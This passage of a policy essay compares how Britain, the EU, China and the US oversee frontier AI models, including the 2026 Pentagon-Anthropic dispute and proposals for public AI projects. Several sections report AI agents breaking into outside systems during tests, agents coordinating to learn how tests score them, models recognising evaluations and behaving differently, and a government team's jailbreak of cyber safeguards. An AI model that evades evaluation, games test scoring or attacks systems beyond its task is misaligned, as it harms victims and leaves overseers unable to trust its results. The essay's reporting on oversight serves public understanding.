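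Britain is a better test of Buchanan's second premise because its institute has had steadier support. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a small task force on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 and narrowed its work to exclude subjects such as bias. The British state has trained no frontier model, and the institute has no power to compel companies. It now has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By Transformer's comparison, it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI.

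Two of the institute's evaluations from spring 2026 show what it can learn about a model. The first tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a long cyberattack by itself. The institute had built a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no security staff to stop the intruder, so the result does not show that Mythos could defeat a well-defended company.

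The other evaluation tested the safeguards meant to make OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refuse to help with cyberattacks. After six hours of work, the institute's specialists had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past such safeguards. It worked on every harmful request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked because the copy it received was wrongly configured.

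OpenAI reported the second result in the document it published with the model. Transformer notes that the equivalent documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because some of its work is classified. But companies have little reason to credit a government office for discoveries it did not make, and they probably would not have changed their products in response to findings they thought were wrong.

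The British case therefore counts against the strict version of the premise, according to which only a state that builds a technology can understand it. Several other things may explain the institute's success, though:

- Access is voluntary. Companies choose which models to supply, when, and in what form, and they may prefer to cooperate with an office that cannot punish them.
- Many of the senior staff came from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI.
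- Pay is flexible. The institute adds a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary and can offer up to about £145,000. That is well below what the companies pay but high for a British official.
- London is the home of Google DeepMind, so the institute can recruit from a large group of specialists without asking them to move.

The second of these matters most for Buchanan's argument. If the institute's experts learned their skills by building models at private companies, then building did produce the understanding, and the state acquired it later by hiring them. The institute also builds some small models itself. In 2025 its researchers worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to train models of about seven billion parameters and test whether removing dangerous material from the training text would make a model safer. These models were far smaller than commercial ones,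 but their trainers faced many of the same problems. The staff therefore have some contributory expertise as well as the ability to discuss the work.

Britain got this expertise without a national AI project, but only by hiring people who had built models elsewhere. It can keep doing so only as long as some of them are willing to leave the companies. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so an official who left OpenAI in 2023 may know little about how it trains models in 2026. The institute's continuing contact with the companies helps keep its knowledge current, but also gives it more reason to stay on good terms with them.

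Rost gives the institute his lowest grade for its ability to correct a model. The institute cannot demand information, require changes or block a release. If a company declines to supply a model before release, nobody has to inform Parliament or the public. Rost gives the institute a better grade for accountability because it publishes many of its findings and its methods, including Inspect, free software that others can use to run similar tests.

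The institute has some influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Since September 2025 the institute's interim director has been a former chief AI officer of GCHQ. These ties let the institute warn the rest of the state about what models can do, though it cannot require companies to act on those warnings.

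### The European AI Office

The European Union, by contrast, started with legal power. Its AI Act of 2024 covers many uses of AI, from medical devices to border control, and leaves most enforcement to national authorities. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had appointed both authorities the law requires. But a single body, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces the rules for the most capable general models.

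The act presumes that a model presents "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. GPT-4 and similar models already qualified when Caputo wrote. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A code of practice explains how to meet them, and most of the leading developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

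Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, which it does mainly through the AI Office:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.
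3. It can order the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access or supplying false information can also lead to a fine.

These powers address the main weakness of the British and American offices. A company can stop cooperating with UK AISI and suffer embarrassment at most, but it breaks the law if it shuts out the AI Office. In principle, the AI Office could respond to a result such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak by requiring the developer to show that it had fixed the problem.

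Little public evidence yet shows how the Office uses these powers. Its requests for documents need not become public, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Fines are likely to take longer still. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against Musk's company X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

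The Office may also struggle with the technical work. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI research, and only some examine models. It has offered outside organisations contracts worth about €9 million for help with testing in areas such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The Air Force used the same method with Ramo-Wooldridge. The Office will need enough specialists of its own to judge the contractors' work, but the Commission's pay scales were not designed to compete with those of AI companies.

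### China's filing system

China has required approval of public chatbots since August 2023, under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) issued with six other bodies. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess its own model, file the results with the regulator's office in its province, and let officials try the model. The central regulator then decides whether to accept the filing. People who had been through the process told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that officials asked the models long lists of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping, and told companies to make changes.

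A technical standard issued in 2024 requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate ones, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

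Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build most of China's leading models, so China is another state that regulates AI systems it did not make. Its officials can do so because they mostly test for answers that the Communist Party forbids, which they already know well and can recognise without a theory of neural networks. The standard is much less useful for finding out whether a model could break into a computer network. China's example shows that legal authority can make companies change their products, but it is little evidence of whether a state can judge the most dangerous abilities of AI without having built it.

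| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) | Cyberspace Administration (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks | No separate figure for AI reviews |
| Budget | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus a loan | About £66 million a year | About €46.5 million in initial funding | No separate figure for AI reviews |
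| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release and with fewer safeguards | Voluntary, often before release | Compulsory if the Commission demands it | Compulsory before public launch |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Orders, withdrawal from the market and fines | Refusal of a filing, suspension of a service and penalties under other laws |
| Published findings | Few since June 2026 | Frequent reports on methods and results | Mainly guidance and the code of practice | Lists of accepted services, without test results |

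The two offices with the best-known testing staff have no power over the companies, and the two that do have power are less well known for testing dangerous capabilities. No government has yet combined testing staff with power over companies to the extent that the NRC does for reactors. The budgets are not strictly comparable, because the European figure covers setting up the Office and its wider duties, but none is large compared with the cost of training a single frontier model.

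### Testing without full understanding

All these arrangements depend on what companies reveal, either in documents or by handing over a model. Rost's main objection is that revealing more may not be enough. He distinguishes six reasons why an overseer may be unable to see what it needs to, and thinks disclosure fully solves only one, trade secrecy. Disclosure helps somewhat when a regulator has too many products to review or when technical committees turn vague legal terms into detailed standards. It does not help when a model behaves differently under test, and Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. It also does not help when a company sets the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results itself, because no outsider is there to use the information. Nor can it provide knowledge that the developers themselves lack.

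But a regulator does not always need to know how something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and drug regulators approve medicines largely on trial evidence of their effects on patients. The British institute tested whether Mythos could complete a 32-step attack and found that it could, without explaining how the model chose each step. Rost himself observes that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding its internal design. He rates the FDA well on its ability to correct AI products because the law lets it recall them.

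The comparison with medicine is limited because an AI model, unlike a drug, may act differently when it is being tested. Testers can partly address this by keeping their questions secret, so that they do not appear in the model's training data, and by examining the steps a model takes as well as its output. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal. Access to a model's internal numbers can also help, even when nobody fully understands them. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that seemed to accompany one model's recognition of a test, and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

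None of these methods can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The difference from nuclear inspection, where officials can count centrifuges and measure uranium, is smaller than Rost suggests. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s measured the declared material correctly but missed the programme they had not been shown. A test of an AI model likewise gives stronger evidence that an ability is present than that it is absent. Mythos's three successes in ten attempts prove that it could complete the simulated attack, but ten failures would not have proved that it couldn't, because a better-designed test might have shown that it could. A regulator can therefore use testing with some confidence to stop or restrict a model that has shown a dangerous ability, but it has much weaker grounds for certifying that a model is safe. At present, the company that built the model does too.

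## The US government and its AI companies in 2026

CAISI's staff can examine an AI model but cannot order its maker to change it. In 2026 other parts of the American government gave orders to AI companies, some of which took effect within a day. In at least one case, officials made little use of what CAISI knew. Buchanan expects a state to have trouble regulating a technology it does not understand, so it matters who had the technical facts in each case, who made the decision and which law allowed it.

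### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for the military, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

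These prohibitions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the rules. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to replace them with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for all AI contracts at the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

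Anthropic's case rested partly on technical knowledge. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon in January that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose targets by itself, and a manufacturer is usually the best source on whether its product is reliable. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. But a manufacturer has no special authority on how far the government should be able to watch its citizens, which is a question for Congress and the courts.

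The Pentagon answered that the government must decide how to fight, and that a supplier must not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Even so, a commander has good reason to worry about needing a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Ukraine had been in that position when Musk refused to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea.

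Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to exclude the company as a danger to national security, but also, in a threat hard to reconcile with the first, to declare it essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Using the act would have given the government something like the power it held over Ford in the Second World War. An order could have removed the restrictions in the contract, if the courts allowed it. But if Claude's training led it to refuse a task, only people who knew how to retrain it could have changed that. The hydrogen bomb programme had a similar limit, because it depended on scientists who were willing to work on it.

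After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The orders also affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. The next day, the NRC turned down a request to use a Claude model, and NASA ended at least some of its access. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

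On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei what seems to have been a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The evidence for the designation

The Pentagon's technical case was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that Claude could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors.

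Anthropic, however, told the court in San Francisco that a model does not change once the military has installed it, and that the company cannot reach it to alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic said, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this account, and by the time Judge Rita Lin ruled, it had backed away from its claim about Anthropic's access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

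Michael's memo contained an error that the Pentagon's own staff could have corrected, since the department helped test each new version of Claude. Lin found nothing in the government's records about those tests, or about why they would fail to catch a hidden bias. The government had relevant expertise, but the officials who made the decision left no sign that they used it. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake with *Columbia*.

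Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts because one of the laws sends disputes straight to the appeals court in Washington. The laws also define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
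| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that her decision blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but objected to penalties that went far beyond that choice.

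In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority held that building in such restrictions counts as manipulating a product, and that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views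 on regulating AI.

The two rulings conflict less on the technical facts than their results suggest. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military already had, and the evidence was that it could not. Katsas was more concerned with what the company might train into a model before delivering it. Testing can find many unwanted refusals but cannot rule out one in a situation nobody tried. This problem affects every supplier, because all the leading American companies train their models to refuse some requests. It is therefore a better reason for the Pentagon to keep several suppliers and strong testers of its own than to single out Anthropic.

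Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to potentially every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

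On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

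For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that the company would not allow Claude to be used for managing battles or developing weapons, which covers much more than the two restrictions the courts described.

Anthropic had gone public the day before, at a valuation of almost two trillion dollars. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but like Google in 2018, it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The government had used its power over contracts to exclude Anthropic, but this had not made the company accept the terms Hegseth wanted.

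### The export controls of June 2026

Other officials were working with Anthropic while the lawsuits continued. In April the company briefed several agencies on its Mythos model and later gave government partners access to it. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. On 9 June Anthropic published its safety assessment of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department put both models under export controls.

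This decision was based on information from Amazon, where a researcher had found a jailbreak that might let criminals use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls the decision-making that followed a "frenzied process". Amazon was well placed to find the problem because it has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. CAISI played only a minor part, despite its recent testing.

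Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months. If so, the discovery was less of an emergency than officials thought, and controlling only the two newest models would not have removed the danger. But the same jailbreak can do more harm with a more capable model. Weighing these points required comparing what Fable 5 and its predecessors could do once the jailbreak had removed their safeguards, which is the kind of comparison CAISI was set up to make.

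The government still had good reason to act quickly. Withdrawing a model after a cyberattack does not undo the attack, whereas the government can lift a temporary restriction if the danger turns out to be small. No American law was written to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, and even the 2023 order on reporting had not given the government that power, but export law let the Commerce Department act immediately. The company was also not the best judge of whether a pause was necessary, because it would lose money from one.

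But export law was a poor fit for a model that customers use over the internet. It normally applies when goods, software or technical information cross a border. Customers abroad can send Claude questions and receive answers while the model itself stays on computers in the United States. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which a foreign citizen receives controlled technology inside the United States. If using Claude counts as receiving the technology, letting a French engineer in California use it could require a licence. Reddie says it is still disputed whether the law clearly supports this reading.

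Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone, including Americans. Reddie suggests this may partly have served a political purpose, since it made the drawbacks of the controls obvious. But a company with very many users would also have had trouble checking each one's citizenship at short notice.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners", which included major American companies and government agencies. The company no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations on his list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The original order could have barred some of the people who built the model from working on it. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

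The order was much easier to enforce than the encryption controls of the 1990s, because Anthropic kept its models on computers it controlled and could withdraw them from every user. The same order would achieve little if a company had already published its model for anyone to download. The government therefore has the most power over companies that do not publish their models, even though it may know less about those models than about ones CAISI can download.

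Reddie also warns that controls on the use of a model shift responsibility to its maker. Anthropic would have to decide who its customers were, watch what they did and intervene if they seemed dangerous. The company has more of the necessary expertise than the government, but it earns money from the people it would have to turn away.

### What the government learned from companies

An intrusion in July showed how much a government may depend on an AI company to explain an accident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, suffered an attack between 11 and 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI published its account in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

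Two outside organizations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, published their own reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Such a conclusion requires a record of what the agents wrote as they worked, which the developer normally holds. METR and Redwood could interpret such records but had no legal power to demand them. The government had no standing body to lead such an investigation, because it had not revived the Cyber Safety Review Board.

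Disclosure could take longer when no victim spoke up first. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. A well-run agency can detect an intruder in its own network, as the State Department did in 2023, but its staff would have trouble telling that the intruder was an AI model in a company's training run unless the company told them.

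The companies also made the first decisions about what to do. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was costly, which suggests that the company took the problem seriously. But no federal safety regulator had decided that it was necessary or would decide when it was safe to resume. The NRC, by contrast, keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant.

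Federal officials did have some general powers. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, but its staff are mainly lawyers and economists, so it would probably need outside help to judge whether a company's explanation of its agents' behaviour was correct.

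### The White House accord

Trump chose voluntary commitments for the industry as a whole. On 29 September he and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld the company's designation as a risk to the Pentagon.

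Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the following weekend, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its report is due within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for parts of the accord. CNA lists them from a White House statement:

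- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, it is to announce a process for checking its models' behaviour in critical areas, including whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

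Much of this resembles the rules for company accounts, which Clayton helped enforce as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress required American public companies to have independent audit committees and their executives to vouch for internal controls. But Congress also created a public board to inspect the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such penalties. AI auditors also lack standards for deciding whether a model is safe that are comparable to the detailed common standards accountants use to check a company's books, and the accord leaves the companies to set their own.

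Companies could still learn more about their own models through the accord. A board committee that receives an auditor's report will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned it. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, is also private, but all the utilities share it and the NRC can close a plant whose owner ignores it. Under the accord, each AI company will hire its own auditor, and no federal agency gains the power to act on the findings.

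At the December meeting, officials also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The government has the NSA's cryptographers, who do not depend on the AI industry, so it can probably judge a company's claim about encryption better than a claim that the company's newest model will follow instructions.

Congress may have more trouble getting its own information. Late in 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks for information about their government work, and to cooperate with the White House on the answers, according to a summary beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. Several of the accord's signatories sell to the government, so if members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 ask them about that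 work, the White House will know about the request before the members get an answer.

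## Proposals for a different division of work

Under the White House accord, AI companies build the models, set the standards for testing them and hire the auditors. Many people, including some who run those companies, want a different arrangement. If Buchanan is right that a state learns about a technology by building it, the most direct response would be for the US government to start building AI itself.

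### A national AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of such a project by 2027 or 2028. He did not believe it would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Officials would direct the leading laboratories and cloud companies, perhaps much as they direct defence contractors, rather than write the software themselves. The main researchers would move to a secure site.

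That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The government would fund and direct the program while companies did most of the work, as at Hanford. But DuPont wanted to leave the nuclear business after the war, whereas AI companies already sell their models to the public.

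The government would also have much less financial weight than it had in 1944 or 1966. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. A 2009 Congressional Research Service study gives about the same share for the peak years of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. For comparison, Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results of 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year.

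| | Spending in the year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | About $0.9 billion | About 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | About $3 billion | About 0.4% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 (planned) | About $725 billion | About 2.3% |

The last share assumes an American economy of roughly $32 trillion, of which 0.4 per cent is about $130 billion, less than a fifth of what the four companies planned to spend. The comparison is rough because their total includes foreign data centres, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, and because a national project could rent some of its computers. But Groves could make up for weak technical judgement by paying for several processes at once, and an official with an Apollo-sized budget could not do that today.

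Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of Scale AI) object to a national project for a different reason. They argue that one country's bid to dominate through AI threatens its rivals even if it fails. If the country keeps control of a superintelligent system, it can overpower them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, through cyberattacks that spoil the training or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the threat of it already deters such a bid, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

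A supporter of the project could reply that private laboratories face the same threat and are worse at protecting themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is needed to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe several corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects", so by their reasoning a rival might attack a company. Government ownership would still make the military purpose harder to deny.

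Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour a race assume, then the race could provoke a war, the winner might lose control of the system, and the few people who commanded it could escape democratic limits. They prefer cooperation with China that each side can verify. The commission's supporters would answer that China may race anyway. The disagreement is largely about verification, which the Baruch Plan negotiators never reached.

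Even if both criticisms are correct, officials would learn from a national project, though how much would depend on whom the government hired. They would also become responsible for the project's schedule, as the AEC was when it approved the Fermi reactor against the advice of its own experts. Congress would therefore need to give safety decisions to a separate agency.

### Public laboratories and computers

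Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, would leave the companies in business and build a public alternative beside them. Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal worked in the White House for seven years. They want the government to own and run data centres, organise public data, train its own models and employ the people who do this work. They would also apply rules that the United States long used for railways and other utilities:

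- Structural separation would stop a company that controls essential infrastructure from also selling services that depend on it. Congress once barred railways from owning the coal they carried, for example. A strict version for AI could force Google to choose between chips, cloud computing and models.
- Non-discrimination rules would make chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers serve all customers on equal terms.
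- Limits on foreign ownership would apply where national security was at stake.

The proposal treats staff as the critical element of the plan. It argues that years of contracting out have left agencies paying high fees for work of uneven quality, and that employees who build AI systems could also judge what companies offer. Von Braun's engineers at Huntsville, who could tell when a company was overcharging, are good evidence for the second point.

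Existing public programmes do not go nearly this far. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme, depends on companies to contribute much of the computing power it gives academics. A private contractor developed and ran the Defense Department's shared AI platform. The Biden administration asked for $455 million for an Energy Department AI programme, while the four technology companies planned to spend about 1,600 times as much in 2026. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for science, called the Genesis Mission, but it too works with private companies.

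Critics say that the United States needs its largest technology companies to stay ahead of China, and that rules on market structure would weaken them. Some cite Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a monopoly and invented a great deal. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a heavily regulated monopoly, and that technology companies do not always act in the national interest, since many sell or manufacture in China. Their first point is fair, but AT&T also turned down the ARPANET while it was regulated, so Bell Laboratories is weak evidence for either side.

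It is harder to say how large a public model must be for officials to learn anything useful from it. The AEC's small-scale cooling tests raised the same question about reactors. UK AISI can use its small models to study how a change in training affects behaviour, but some dangerous abilities appear only in much larger models. A public laboratory would therefore still need access to the companies' systems.

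Sitaraman and Pascal add that if a model proves extremely dangerous, public employees in a classified facility should be the first to encounter it. They say the government generally keeps dangerous materials and secrets safe, but Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos. They make a better argument about incentives, which is that a public laboratory has no product to launch. Its managers may still want to show Congress quick results, however.

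### A company with public and private owners

Congress could also combine public and private owners in one organisation, as it did with COMSAT in 1962. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an international version, in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would jointly build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. They would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it worked, bring in the remaining private projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Governments could persuade companies to join by controlling access to the best chips.

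Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and partner governments. The partners are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, and the tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon they get their aircraft. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and extra costs. He also mentions Intelsat, and thinks both are closer comparisons than CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often propose as a model for AI, because CERN's work has little military use.

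Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race. The national project ranks first on security. The private project ranks first on feasibility, and the allied project ranks last. Belfield presents these rankings as his own judgements and as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

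Belfield's argument about cost has become weaker since 2024. He wrote then that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", and that a trillion-dollar one would probably need a state. In July 2026 Amazon's chief executive said that the company would spend about $220 billion that year. Amazon is not putting all of this into one cluster, but private investors have invested much more than Belfield expected, so the companies need public money less.

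Intelsat's members resented the American majority, and allies would probably want more than a minority vote in a project of this importance. If they got it, the governments would have to agree quickly on safety decisions. This might be hard, since ELDO's member governments could not coordinate their work on the three stages of a rocket.

A government also learns little from part-ownership alone. The FCC needed NASA's technical advice even though COMSAT's board included presidential appointees. In August 2025 the American government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without taking a board seat. A public shareholder can share in the profits, which would satisfy part of Mazzucato's complaint, but it also has a financial reason to oppose costly safety rules.

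### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Ball later helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI. His system would work like this:

1. A legislature lets the government authorise private bodies to oversee AI developers.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one.
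3. The body checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law would otherwise demand.
4. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

The body would examine the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. Ball prefers this to rules for individual models because companies now update models constantly. He also wants several private bodies, so they can try different methods and compete on cost and quality.

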